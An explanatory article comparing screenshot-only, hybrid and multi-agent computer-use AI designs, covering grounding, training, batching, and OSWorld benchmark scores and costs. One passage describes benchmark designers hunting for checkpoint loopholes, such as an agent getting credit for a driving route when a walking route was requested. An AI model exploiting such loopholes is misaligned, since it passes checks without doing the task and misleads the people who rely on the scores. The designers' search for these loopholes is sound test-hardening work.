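# Computer-use agents that click and agents that also write code: how screenshot-based and hybrid designs compare

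## What is a computer-use agent, and which designs are being compared?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a user's task by operating a computer's software over many steps. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent opens applications, reads their contents, makes changes and stops when it judges the goal met. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, it produces a result such as a saved file or a submitted form. Most of these agents work roughly as a person does, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Some also write and run code, and some divide the job among several agents. These design choices affect how much the work costs, how it fails and how easy it is to check.

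Suppose an employee returns from a work trip with five receipts in her email, most of them PDF attachments. She asks an agent to copy the figures from the receipts into a spreadsheet and submit the company's expense form, which exists only as a page on an internal website. Part of this job is handling data in files, which a program can do without opening a window, but the form was built for people to click through. Office work typically mixes these two kinds of task, which is why the agent's design matters.

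### The parts of an agent

The model is a neural network that takes in text and images and produces text. For the expense task, it identifies which emails are receipts and which number on a hotel bill is the total, and it chooses what to do next. It cannot press a key or open a file by itself. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, does that. The harness gives the model its instructions and list of tools, records what has happened so far, carries out the actions the model specifies, and feeds back the results.

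*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that take on digital work, defines an agent as the model and the harness together. The workspace is separate from the agent and consists of the files, applications, records and messages that the work is about, such as the employee's mailbox and the expense website. Under this definition, a company that runs the same model in two different harnesses has two different agents, so naming only the models doesn't fully identify the agents being compared.

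Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who want to have the company's Claude models control a desktop, describes a loop in which the model chooses actions and the developer's application carries them out. The application sends Claude the request along with 17 tools. One takes a screenshot, one enlarges a region of it, and most of the others click, drag, scroll, type or press keys. Claude replies with the name of a tool and its details, for example a left click at the point 512 pixels across and 742 pixels down. The application performs that click in a virtual machine and sends the result back to Claude. The loop runs until Claude replies without requesting a tool, or until it reaches a limit that the developer has set.

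A step is one turn of the loop, in which the model observes and acts. Steps vary greatly in size. Claude can return several actions in one step, such as a click, some typing and a final screenshot, and an agent that writes code can put a whole script into one step. A design that takes ten steps on the receipts has therefore not necessarily done less work than one that takes forty.

A screenshot observation is a picture of the display, so the agent has to work out from pixels that a grey rectangle is a button and that the button sends the form. Grounding means turning an intention such as "press Submit" into the right place on the screen. The windows, buttons and menus make up the graphical user interface, or GUI. A GUI-only agent observes screenshots and acts only through mouse and keyboard events.

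The screen shows part of the program state, which is made up of files, databases and application data. A spreadsheet window, for example, may display forty rows of a file that has four thousand. Code can access the file without using the window. A shell command is a line of text that tells the operating system to do something, such as move every PDF in the downloads folder to a folder named Receipts. People and programs enter these commands in the command-line interface, or CLI. An agent can also use a short script in a language such as Python to open each receipt as a file, pick out the amount and write it to the spreadsheet without clicking.

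Besides working from pixels or files, an agent can read the accessibility tree an application exposes, which is the structured description of its controls that screen readers for blind users rely on. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a tree of elements with roles, names, values, states and supported operations. For the expense form, one entry might record a text box named "Amount" that is currently empty and accepts typed text. An agent can address that box by reference instead of searching for its coordinates. However, the tree covers only what each application's developers chose to expose. According to the paper, content that an application draws for itself may have no entry, and items in a long list can be missing until the application displays them.

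### Which actions, and how many agents?

These systems differ in whether the agent can use only the GUI or both the GUI and code, and in whether a single agent does everything or several share the work. Discussions of them often conflate these two differences.

For actions, Song, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CoAct-1*, give a compact definition. They write $A_{\text{GUI}}$ for the set of clicks, keystrokes and similar events that an ordinary GUI agent can choose from, and enlarge it to

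$$A = A_{\text{GUI}} \cup A_{\text{Code}},$$

where $A_{\text{Code}}$ holds scripts in Python or in Bash, a common language for shell commands. An agent or system that can use both on the same machine is a hybrid agent. The argument for having both is that they are good at different things. As *OS-Helix* (2026) puts the case, the GUI gives visual access to arbitrary applications, while code manipulates program state efficiently and precisely. *OS-Helix* also distinguishes code-only agents. One of those could fill in the employee's spreadsheet, but it would get stuck at the expense form if the website offered no way in for programs.

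The division of labour that matters most here is between an orchestrator and workers. The orchestrator splits the task, assigns the parts and decides when the work is finished. Each worker carries out one sub-task and reports back.

Whether an agent uses code is independent of whether it divides the work among several components. Agent S2 and its successor Agent S2.5 act only through the GUI, but they use a planner to set sub-goals and separate grounding models to find the places on the screen. Hybrid Computer Use, a system from Microsoft Research and two Chinese universities, gives a single agent access to code, the accessibility tree and the GUI, with no planner or subagents. CoAct-1 differs from the plain screenshot agent in both respects, since its orchestrator assigns each sub-task to either a programmer agent or a GUI operator agent.

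| | One agent | Several agents or models share the work |
|---|---|---|
| **GUI only** | A vendor's native computer-use loop, such as the one Anthropic documents, with no other tools added | A planner with separate grounding models, such as Agent S2 |
| **GUI and code** | One agent that holds both kinds of tool, such as Hybrid Computer Use by Wang and colleagues | An orchestrator with a programmer and a GUI operator, such as CoAct-1 by Song and colleagues |

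Two systems in the same row or column nominally differ in one respect, while two on a diagonal differ in both. If CoAct-1 does better than a single agent that works from screenshots, the reason might be the code or the delegation. It might also be the models, because CoAct-1 uses three different OpenAI models for its orchestrator, programmer and GUI operator. A fair test of whether code helps would hold the model and the number of agents fixed and change only the tools.

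*OpenGCUA* (2026) highlights when an agent can choose between GUI and code, which the table does not show. In a multi-agent hybrid, the orchestrator chooses once per sub-task, and the chosen worker can use only its own tools. A single model with both kinds of tool can choose again at every step. A plain GUI agent has no such choice. At each step it receives a screenshot and performs one GUI action, and its memory is whatever the harness keeps, such as the last few screenshots.

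Some systems do not fit neatly into one cell. Anthropic's loop belongs in the top-left cell only if the developer supplies no other tools. Anthropic's own quick-start example also includes a shell tool and a text editor, which Claude typically uses alongside the screen, and these make the agent a hybrid.

OpenAI's designs are harder to classify because it gives developers two ways to connect a model to a desktop. The model can return structured mouse and keyboard actions, much as Claude does. Or it can write scripts with PyAutoGUI, a Python library that moves the mouse and presses keys, so that one call can include loops and conditions as well as a run of clicks. OpenAI recommends the scripts for its GPT-6 Astra model. An agent that writes these scripts is still working through the GUI as long as they only move the mouse, press keys and take screenshots. If the developer also lets the script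 open the spreadsheet file directly, the agent is a hybrid, because it can then access the program's state without going through the GUI.

### The expense report, done two ways

A single GUI-only agent starts with a screenshot of the desktop. It finds the mail program, clicks it, and gets a new screenshot showing the inbox. It opens the first receipt, reads the total from the image (enlarging the region if the print is small), switches to the spreadsheet, clicks a cell and types the number. It does the same for the other four receipts. Then it opens the expense page in the browser, clicks into each field, types the values, presses Submit and takes another screenshot to check for a confirmation. The agent reads every figure from a screenshot and types it in, and it judges its progress from what it has seen on the screen.

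An orchestrator with two workers divides the task between them. It might first have the GUI operator save the five attachments from the mail program to a folder. Once the operator reports back, the orchestrator gives the programmer the folder's location and requests a spreadsheet with the date, merchant and amount of each receipt. The programmer writes and runs a script. If one of the PDFs turns out to be a scanned image and the script fails, the programmer reads the error message and revises the script until it works. The orchestrator then sends the GUI operator to the expense page with the total and the file's location. It reviews the operator's summary and a final screenshot, and either declares the task finished or assigns more work. This way, fewer figures have to be read from the screen or typed into it. But the orchestrator's information about the receipts comes mainly from its workers'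 reports, so an amount that the programmer misread can reach the form without the orchestrator having viewed the receipt.

### Products in late 2026

Commercial products mix these designs, and their makers tend to treat using the screen as a last resort. Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for non-programming office work. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, it plans a task, runs code and shell commands in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, and coordinates sub-agents for complex work. One suggested use, turning a folder of receipts into a formatted expense report, is close to the employee's request.

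According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, for tasks in the user's own applications, Claude first tries connectors, which are ready-made links to services such as Gmail or Slack, and then a browser. Clicking and typing on the screen, a feature still in beta, comes last. Cowork therefore belongs in the bottom row of the table, although its code runs on a server rather than on the user's desktop, where it clicks.

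OpenAI's Codex started as a coding agent and has also moved toward more general computer work. In July 2026, OpenAI merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app. Its announcement, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), reported that more than 5 million people used Codex each week, over 1 million of them for work outside software development. It also introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and similar files, and described how ChatGPT can click, type and move files across a user's applications. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* still presents Codex as a separate view in that app, for software development and technical work.

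Codex has a terminal and local files to work with, and OpenAI's *Computer Use* reserves GUI control for tasks where command-line tools or structured integrations are not enough. Even then, Codex may not rely mainly on screenshots. MacStories' April 2026 review, *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*, describes a feature that can read more of an application's contents than a screenshot shows, with screenshots and clicks at coordinates as fallbacks. The version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's machines gained GUI control only recently. Punto Informatico's *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop* reported on 2 December 2026 that it can now use a browser and a desktop in its cloud environment, for example to reproduce a bug and then check the fix.

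OpenClaw, an assistant that people can reach through chat applications, has grown quickly. Simon Willison (2026) traced its titles from a WhatsApp auto-reply tool in November 2025 to "OpenClaw — Personal AI Assistant" at the end of January 2026. The representative tools in its documentation run shell commands, edit files, operate a browser and delegate to sub-agents. They don't include general mouse-and-keyboard control of a desktop, although plugins can add tools. OpenClaw is thus a hybrid mainly inside the browser. It could attempt the employee's expense form, which is a web page, but would probably need a plugin to operate an old accounting program with only windows and buttons.

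## How does an agent operate a desktop from screenshots alone?

GUI-only agents are meant for software that has only windows and buttons, such as an old accounting program. Anthropic's first computer use tool, from October 2024, was limited to the screen, mouse and keyboard. According to its instructions, which Willison reproduced, the model had no terminal and had to click desktop icons to start applications. The loop of screenshots and actions has changed little since then, but models have become far better at clicking accurately.

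### One turn of the loop

Suppose the employee's screen is 1920 × 1080 pixels and the agent has just filled in the last field of the expense form. The harness captures the display and shrinks the image, here to 1280 × 720, because models accept images only up to a certain size. Anthropic's guide *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (May 2026) gives the limit for most Claude models of the time as 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. A 1280 × 720 image has about 80% of that total.

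The harness then sends the model the screenshot, the user's goal and a record of the earlier turns. The model processes all of this as tokens, the small units into which it divides text and images. One screenshot takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens. Anthropic found that clicks are more accurate when the instruction comes before the image, since the model then processes the image with the target already in its context.

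The model replies with an action, for example a left click at the point (640, 300). This point lies in the shrunken picture, so the harness has to scale it back up before it can press Submit on the real screen:

$$x_{\text{screen}} = 640 \times \frac{1920}{1280} = 960, \qquad y_{\text{screen}} = 300 \times \frac{1080}{720} = 450.$$

If the developer forgets this conversion, the click lands 320 pixels too far left and 150 pixels too high. Some models use a fixed grid instead of pixels. Google's guide to *Computer Use* with its Gemini models describes a grid where both coordinates run from 0 to 999, whatever the image size. The same button is at about (500, 417) on this grid. To convert that to pixels, the harness multiplies x by the screen's width and y by its height, then divides each by 1,000.

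Next, the harness turns the coordinates into an input event. In OpenAI's sample code for a Linux desktop, a utility called xdotool moves the pointer there and clicks. The harness then pauses so the application can respond. Anthropic's sample code waits half a second after a click, while Google's waits for the page to load and then one more second. A new screenshot starts the next turn. The agent always decides from a still image, so a pop-up that moves between the screenshot and the click can make it miss.

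In the language of reinforcement learning, the agent follows a policy, which is a rule that maps a situation to an action. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), about an agent from Alibaba, writes it as

$$(r_t, \mathbf{a}_t) = \pi_\theta(I, o_t, h_t).$$

Here $I$ is the user's instruction, $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, and $h_t$ is the history of earlier observations, reasoning and actions. The policy $\pi$, with trained weights $\theta$, produces reasoning $r_t$ and an action $\mathbf{a}_t$. Qwen-UI-Agent is a hybrid, so its observations can include the output of shell commands. For a GUI-only agent, $o_t$ is just the screenshot, so if the expense website stores a wrong total but displays the right one, neither $o_t$ nor $h_t$ contains evidence of the error.

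The set of actions is small. OpenAI's computer tool has nine: click, double-click, move, drag, scroll, type, press keys, wait and take a screenshot. Anthropic's 17 tools are more specific, with separate ones for left, right and middle clicks, for instance. Neither list has an action for opening a file or for reading a field's text directly. The agent has to find everything in the screenshot, although it can use keyboard shortcuts where the mouse is awkward, as Anthropic recommends for drop-down menus and scrollbars.

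### Why finding the button is hard

Once the model has selected an action, such as pressing Submit, it still has to locate the button on the screen. This skill is called grounding, and researchers test it separately from whole tasks. The model gets a screenshot and an instruction and returns a point, which counts as correct if it falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the target.

The early tests were too easy. The older ScreenSpot benchmark used cropped screenshots in which the target filled 2.01% of the image on average, according to *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025). For their new benchmark, Li, Meng and colleagues asked people with at least five years' experience in programs such as AutoCAD, Photoshop and MATLAB to record full screens from their work. It has 1,581 instructions from 23 applications, and the average target fills 0.07% of the screen. On a 1920 ×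 1080 display, a square target of that size would be about 38 pixels wide, compared with about 204 pixels at ScreenSpot's average. The best model they tested in early 2025 found 18.9% of the targets.

That figure is now out of date. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), published in November by a Shanghai company, reports 93.3% for its largest model, NorthCUA-Pro, and 88.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. NorthCUA-Pro worked from the full screenshot, without zooming in. The smallest NorthCUA model, NorthCUA-Nano, scored 72.9%.

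Small targets are one source of difficulty. For targets less than 16 pixels wide or tall, Nano's accuracy was 53.4% and Pro's was 92.1%, though the benchmark has only 88 such targets. Shrinking the screenshot makes small targets even smaller. In Anthropic's example, a 16-pixel checkbox on a 3840 × 2160 display is only about 5 pixels wide in a 1280 × 720 image.

Icons are a separate problem from text because the model can read a button labelled "Submit" but has to know what an unlabelled symbol means. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* gives the example of a virtual bass guitar whose buttons stand for playing techniques. The symbol for "Legato Slide" means little to anyone who hasn't read the manual, so the team added descriptions from manuals to its training data. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Nano found 55.0% of the icons and Pro found 90.2%. In *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model found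 72.0% of text targets but 32.9% of icons, even after training that had improved both.

Examining part of a screenshot more closely can help an agent click in the right place. Li and colleagues had a general model, GPT-4o, suggest likely areas of the screen for a grounding model to search, which raised accuracy from 18.9% to 48.1% without any new training. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), a similar method of inspecting regions raised one model's icon accuracy in engineering design programs from 14.1% to 40.6%. But clicks did not become more accurate when Anthropic cut screenshots into tiles and sent them separately. The benefit seems to come more from narrowing the search to the right area than from adding detail everywhere.

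The target may also be missing from the screen. On another benchmark, OSWorld-G, NorthCUA-Pro located 91.7% of visible targets but correctly declined only 75.9% of requests for targets that were not there. A working agent would respond to the other 24.1% of those requests by clicking on something else.

These percentages don't translate directly into task completion rates. If each click had a 93.3% chance of landing and any miss ended the task, an agent would complete a twenty-click task about 25% of the time, since $0.933^{20} \approx 0.25$. Real agents have better odds, partly because ordinary interfaces are easier than AutoCAD's. With a method that crops the screen step by step, GPT-5.5 scored 96.8% on everyday phone, desktop and web screens in *GUI-Lens* (2026). *MHVF* (2026) lists 87.9% for the same model and method on ScreenSpot-Pro. An agent also gets another screenshot after a miss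 and can try again if it notices the miss and the miss did no lasting damage.

### How native agents learn

A native agent is a single model that learns the whole task, from reading the screen to producing the coordinates. UI-TARS, which ByteDance released in 2025, was a milestone for this approach. It learned first from demonstrations and then from reinforcement learning. According to *CUA-Master* (2026), its successor, UI-TARS-2, added terminal and file operations, which makes it a hybrid. NorthCUA still follows the original UI-TARS training recipe, in three stages.

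In the first stage, the model learns from more than 100,000 recorded attempts at tasks, totalling over 4 million GUI steps, plus about 40,000 grounding examples. At each recorded step, it is trained to predict the next response. The second stage uses only about 3,000 recordings, but each is around a hundred steps long, and a script has confirmed that each ended in the right result. For a task such as exporting a report, the script might check that the PDF exists and contains the right figures.

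When the model acts by itself, its mistakes lead to situations that no recorded demonstration covers. In the third stage, it therefore practises on about 1,500 desktop tasks and 500 web tasks (on the web tasks, it also receives information about the page's structure). It makes several attempts at the same task from the same starting point, and a script scores each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above it, so the algorithm makes the choices in those attempts more likely, and each failure is 0.25 below it, so the algorithm makes those choices less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the comparison, so the team selects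 tasks on which the model succeeds only some of the time.

Most of the improvement on long tasks came before this last stage. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop jobs, NorthCUA-Pro fully completed 9.3% of the tasks after the first stage, 27.3% after the second and 30.6% after the third. Each stage changes the data as well as the method, so these figures do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

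*OS-Helix* distinguishes this kind of reinforcement learning from the kind that trains only grounding, where the reward depends on a single click or action. Grounding needs special attention because the model writes coordinates as text, digit by digit. In *Towards Scalable Lightweight GUI Agents via Multi-role Orchestration* (2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that ordinary training on demonstrations left small but systematic errors in the coordinates. To reduce these errors, they gave more weight to the parts of the output the model was least certain about, often the coordinates, and later rewarded predicted points for being close to the target.

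The scripts that grade an agent's attempts during training can inspect files and application data. A GUI-only agent in deployment has no such script, so it has to judge from the screen whether it has finished.

### Several models that share one mouse

In 2025 many developers paired a large general model, which planned well but clicked poorly, with specialised grounding models that found the coordinates to click. Agent S2, from that year, had several grounders. Wang, Zheng and colleagues list a large version of UI-TARS for visual targets, the text-recognition program Tesseract for words, and UNO, the programming interface of the LibreOffice office suite, for structured content. Because it used UNO, Agent S2 was not a pure clicking agent when it worked on spreadsheets. In GTA1, a Salesforce system also from 2025, the planner proposed several actions at each step, a judge model picked one, and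 a grounding model found the coordinates.

Both systems have also been superseded, but dividing the work can still make sense for small models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that a small model struggles to read the screen, plan and act all at once, but does each task reliably when it is separate. Their 3-billion-parameter model can take four roles in turn, describing the screen, planning, choosing one action and carrying it out. This requires several model calls for every click. The model can also do just the clicking for a stronger planner.

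The original reason for a separate grounder has weakened for the largest models. In May 2026, Anthropic said that Sonnet 4.6 clicked more precisely and Opus 4.6 reasoned better, but that Opus 4.7 roughly matched Sonnet 4.6's precision. In the NorthCUA comparison, the general model Claude Opus 5.5 beat every specialised GUI model outside the NorthCUA family on ScreenSpot-Pro.

### Batches of actions and piles of screenshots

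Filling in four fields of the expense form takes eight actions, a click and some typing for each field. An agent that takes one action per turn needs eight model calls. With batching, the model returns all eight actions as an ordered list, and the harness carries them out before calling the model again. In the formula above, $\mathbf{a}_t$ then stands for a sequence of actions instead of a single one. Anthropic still called batching experimental in May 2026, but the current version of its tool includes it as standard.

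The drawback of batching is that the model plans the later actions without seeing what the earlier ones did. Anthropic tells developers to run the actions in order, stop at the first one that fails and report the rest as not executed. This catches actions the harness can't perform, such as a click outside the display, but a click that lands in the neighbouring field counts as a success, so the agent goes on to type the hotel bill into the box for train fares. Anthropic advises using batches for steps that don't depend on one another's visible results, such as filling in a form, and avoiding them when the agent is exploring or recovering from an error. Claude usually ends a batch with a screenshot, which gives it a chance to notice mistakes.

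Screenshots also accumulate, and at 1,500 tokens each, they take up 75,000 tokens by the fiftieth turn of a task if the harness keeps them all. Since each request repeats the history, the images add up to about 1.9 million tokens over the fifty turns. Caching lets the provider reuse its work on the unchanged part of a request, which cuts the price of that part to about a tenth, but the cached images still count toward the model's token limit. In the May guide, Anthropic warned that a model with room for 200,000 tokens can run out in well under 100 screenshots.

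Developers limit the buildup of old screenshots in different ways. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), on a native agent from the makers of the Qwen models, describes keeping 20 active screenshots and removing older ones in blocks of ten, because removing one every turn would repeatedly invalidate the cache. NorthCUA's harness also drops old images, but it keeps a text record of the agent's actions and marks recent screenshots to show where the agent clicked or dragged. When the text also grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary that omits old coordinates, since they may no longer match anything on the screen.

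When a screenshot is deleted, the agent loses anything it saw only there unless it wrote it down. For example, it may read a hotel total early on and need it for a form sixty steps later. NorthCUA's harness therefore has a notes tool where the agent can store such values. For its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic advises developers not to delete old screenshots themselves, because each deletion invalidates the reasoning that the model recorded afterwards. It suggests using smaller screenshots and summaries instead.

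### The case for working this way

The main argument for restricting an agent to the screen is generality. Nearly all programs designed for people have a screen interface, but many have only a partial interface for other programs, or none. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* argues that an agent that can operate the GUI does not need every service to provide a dedicated programming interface. It can use the company's expense page as it stands, and the developer doesn't have to write a new connection for each application. Qwen-CUA uses the same keyboard-and-mouse interface for both browsers and desktop programs.

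Another advantage is that the application's usual checks and updates still run. When the agent types a number into a spreadsheet window, the program normally recalculates the formulas that depend on it, keeps the cell's format and adds the change to the undo history. The expense page may reject an impossible date or fill in the employee's department. A script that writes directly to the file or database has to reproduce these effects, and its author may not know about all of them.

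The agent can in principle operate any program, but it can use only what appears in its screenshots. Anthropic notes that some drop-down menus in a browser belong to the operating system and don't show up in a capture of the page. The model then seems to fail at a simple click because it cannot see the menu. Anthropic also warns that the loop may be too slow for work where speed matters, and that complex spreadsheet operations may take several attempts.

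An agent restricted to the mouse and keyboard can still write and run code. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes a task in which the agent had to produce an animation in a presentation program. It opened a terminal, typed in scripts, and went back to the presentation to check the playback. A GUI-only agent can do this on any desktop that has a terminal, but it has to enter the code as keystrokes and read the output from a screenshot.

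## How are these agents tested, and how well do they score?

Researchers test computer-use agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for deciding whether an agent has succeeded. The main benchmark for desktop work is OSWorld, from XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, and its partners. Scores from its three versions are not interchangeable. The original OSWorld came out in April 2024, a corrected edition called OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, and the much harder OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. The best agents now pass about nine in ten of the older tasks, but the highest published completion rates on OSWorld 2.0 are still below half.

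### How an OSWorld task works

Suppose the agent's task is to add up a column of hotel bills in a spreadsheet and save the sheet as a PDF on the desktop. The test program starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, and prepares it from a configuration file, for example by copying in the spreadsheet and opening it in LibreOffice. The agent receives the instruction and works until it stops or runs out of steps. The test program then collects the relevant files and runs a checking script, which might check that the PDF exists and contains the correct total.

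XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* describes a benchmark of 369 such tasks and 134 checking functions. The tasks cover web and desktop applications, file handling and jobs that span several programs. Eight of them depend on Google Drive and sometimes fail to start, so the lab lets testers leave them out, which is why many published scores are based on 361 tasks.

The script checks only the final state of the machine. As Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out, a model isn't penalised for reaching that state in an unexpected way. An agent that types a formula into the spreadsheet and an agent that runs a Python script can both pass, so GUI-only and hybrid agents can take the same test. About 8% of the tasks are impossible by design, usually because the application lacks the feature the instruction mentions. The agent passes these only by saying that the task can't be done,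 so an agent that said this about every task would score about 8%.

In 2024 the best model did only slightly better, completing 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed 72.36%. XLANG Lab found that models struggled mainly with grounding and with knowing how to operate the software.

### The older tasks are nearly solved

The lab announced the corrected edition in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). It had repaired tasks that users reported as faulty and added support for cloud servers, which cut the time for a full test to less than an hour. It also started a leaderboard of verified results, most of which it produces by running the agents itself under the same settings.

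Yutori, a company that makes its own computer-use agent, keeps a copy of the *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* with results up to August 2026. Among models with only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% in July 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% that October. Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% in August 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 83.4%.

The Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which can also run code, has the highest score on the full board, at 90.2%. Its four-point lead over Fable 5 may not come from code, because the two systems differ in other ways too. In a somewhat closer comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% through the GUI alone and 81.5% inside Pointer Agent, a framework with coding actions. But a framework also brings its own prompts and workflow, so the nine-point difference includes their effects as well as that of code.

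Differences at the top are also small compared with the noise. Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 amounts to about nine tasks, and the board records one run of each. If we treat the tasks as independent, the standard error of an 86% score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{361}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 percentage points. Steel.dev, which collects results from many sources, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 86.1%, a figure from Alibaba's own launch post. It would be rash to call either model the better one on this evidence.

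An agent score of 86% against a human score of 72.36% doesn't establish that agents now beat people at desktop work, because the human figure dates from the original benchmark, before the lab corrected the tasks. Epoch AI also warns that the instructions keep changing, which makes comparisons over time uncertain.

In December 2025, Agent S3, a framework from the company Simular, became the first system to pass the human figure. It scored 72.6% by making ten attempts at each task and selecting one. On the board, Agent S3 with GPT-5 as its model averaged 62.6% with one attempt per task and scored 69.9% with ten. Ten attempts are harmless in a virtual machine that can be reset, but the employee wouldn't want an agent to submit her expense form ten times.

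### OSWorld 2.0: jobs that take a person an hour or more

One task in OSWorld 2.0 closely resembles the employee's expense report. The agent has to submit a claim in a fictional, old-fashioned portal called ExpenseFlow. It reads the company's guide for the account codes and upload rules, looks for receipts and e-tickets in the user's email, and matches them with charges in a bank account. The form also requires personal details that appear only in a previous report. A new email can arrive mid-task and change what the agent should claim. If the evidence is incomplete or inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting.

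*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes 108 workflows of this kind. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours to complete one, roughly 48 times as long as for a task in the original benchmark, and 69.6% take more than an hour. The difficulty is meant to come from steps that depend on one another, not from repetition. Trained annotators created about 90% of the tasks from tutorials, online discussions and their own work. Two other people then completed each task to check that it was solvable and the scoring was fair.

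Live websites change their layout and block automated visitors, so the team built 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat. The team can set what each site contains at the start and inspect it at the end. Each task comes with a consistent set of background material, such as old messages, account records and downloaded files, which the agent has to search for what it needs.

The simulated user is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that answers the agent's questions from a limited set of facts about the task. This lets testers check whether an agent asks when it should, without needing a person to answer. The messages that arrive mid-task test whether the agent keeps checking for new information and revises earlier decisions. These features have little effect on the overall score, though descriptions of the benchmark give them a lot of attention. Ten tasks involve a situation that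 changes partway through, and six require the agent to consult the user.

Tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints. As in the original OSWorld, these apply to the final state, so the agent can do the work in any order. Most are programs that inspect files or website data. A language model judges the rest, such as whether an email suits its context, by answering a list of yes-or-no questions. These judgments make up 11.53% of the total score. The team also looked for loopholes in the checkpoints. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the script checks only the places along the way, an agent could get credit for a driving route.

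In the OSWorld 2.0 team's own tests, the agents observe only screenshots. The Claude models act through Anthropic's computer use tool, and the others write PyAutoGUI scripts. The virtual machine also has a terminal, which the agents used heavily. In the runs analysed, 24.7% of actions were terminal commands and 27.4% were clicks. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort evenly between this kind of work and the GUI. Scores on OSWorld 2.0 therefore don't measure how well a model does by clicking alone.

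### Finished tasks and passed checks

OSWorld 2.0 has two scores. The binary score is the share of tasks on which every check passes. The partial score is the average share of a task's checks that pass, with some checks counting for more than others. If $p_i$ is the weighted share of checks that an agent passes on task $i$, and there are $N$ tasks, then

$$\text{binary} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } p_i = 1}{N}, \qquad \text{partial} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i.$$

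Consider an invented test with ten tasks, each of which has 20 equally weighted checks.

| Tasks | Checks passed on each | Share passed | Finished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 of 20 | 100% | Yes |
| 5 | 12 of 20 | 60% | No |
| 2 | 5 of 20 | 25% | No |
| 1 | 0 of 20 | 0% | No |

The binary score is 20% because the agent finished two of the ten tasks. The partial score is (2 × 100 + 5 × 60 + 2 × 25 + 0) / 10 = 55%. An agent that missed one check on every task would have a partial score of 95% and a binary score of zero.

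Both numbers are useful. With the binary score alone, an agent that copied all five receipts correctly but forgot to press Submit would score the same as one that never opened the mail program. Researchers need to see that difference to tell whether a new model is improving. The employee cares more about the binary score, since the company won't pay a claim it never receives. A nearly finished job can still save her time, but only if she can see what is missing.

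The two scores together also show how far the agent got on the tasks it didn't finish. If $B$ is the binary score and $P$ the partial score, the average partial score on the unfinished tasks is $(P - B)/(1 - B)$. In the invented test, this is 0.35/0.80, or about 44%.

### The June 2026 results and their cost

Real results from June 2026 look much like the invented ones. *OSWORLD 2.0* gives the following averages for runs of up to 500 steps, some with batching and others with one action per step.

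| Model | Actions per step | Binary score | Partial score | Cost per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | 103 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76.10 | 191 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | 161 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | 253 |
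| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | 327 |

Opus 4.8 scored highest but cost by far the most. Users also pay for failed attempts, so the cost per finished task is the cost per attempt divided by the binary score. That comes to about $350 for Opus 4.8 with batching and about $196 for GPT-5.5. MiniMax M3 cost about $52 per finished task, but it finished only five of the 108 tasks. These amounts exclude the time someone would need to check which tasks the agent had finished.

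GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 have almost equal partial scores, but Opus 4.7 finished noticeably more tasks. The Claude models seem to have used their extra tokens to complete work that GPT-5.5 left unfinished, though the models differ in so many other ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of those tokens.

Step counts also need to be read carefully, because an agent can do more work in fewer steps. With batching, Opus 4.8 took about half as many steps as without it but made more tool calls per task, an average of 482 compared with 191.

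Completion rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model finished more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the models in this comparison finished any longer ones. There are only 108 tasks in total, so each group is small and the exact percentages would probably change in a second run. The overall decline is still clear, and a single average doesn't show this large difference between short and long tasks.

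### How far scores have risen since

By early December 2026, the best binary score on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard had more than doubled. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark, lists Claude Opus 5, at maximum effort, with 44.33% of tasks finished and a partial score of 77.67%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 follows at 39.25% and 69.56%. By the formula above, Opus 5 passed about 60% of the checks on the tasks it failed to finish, up from about 43% for Opus 4.8 in June.

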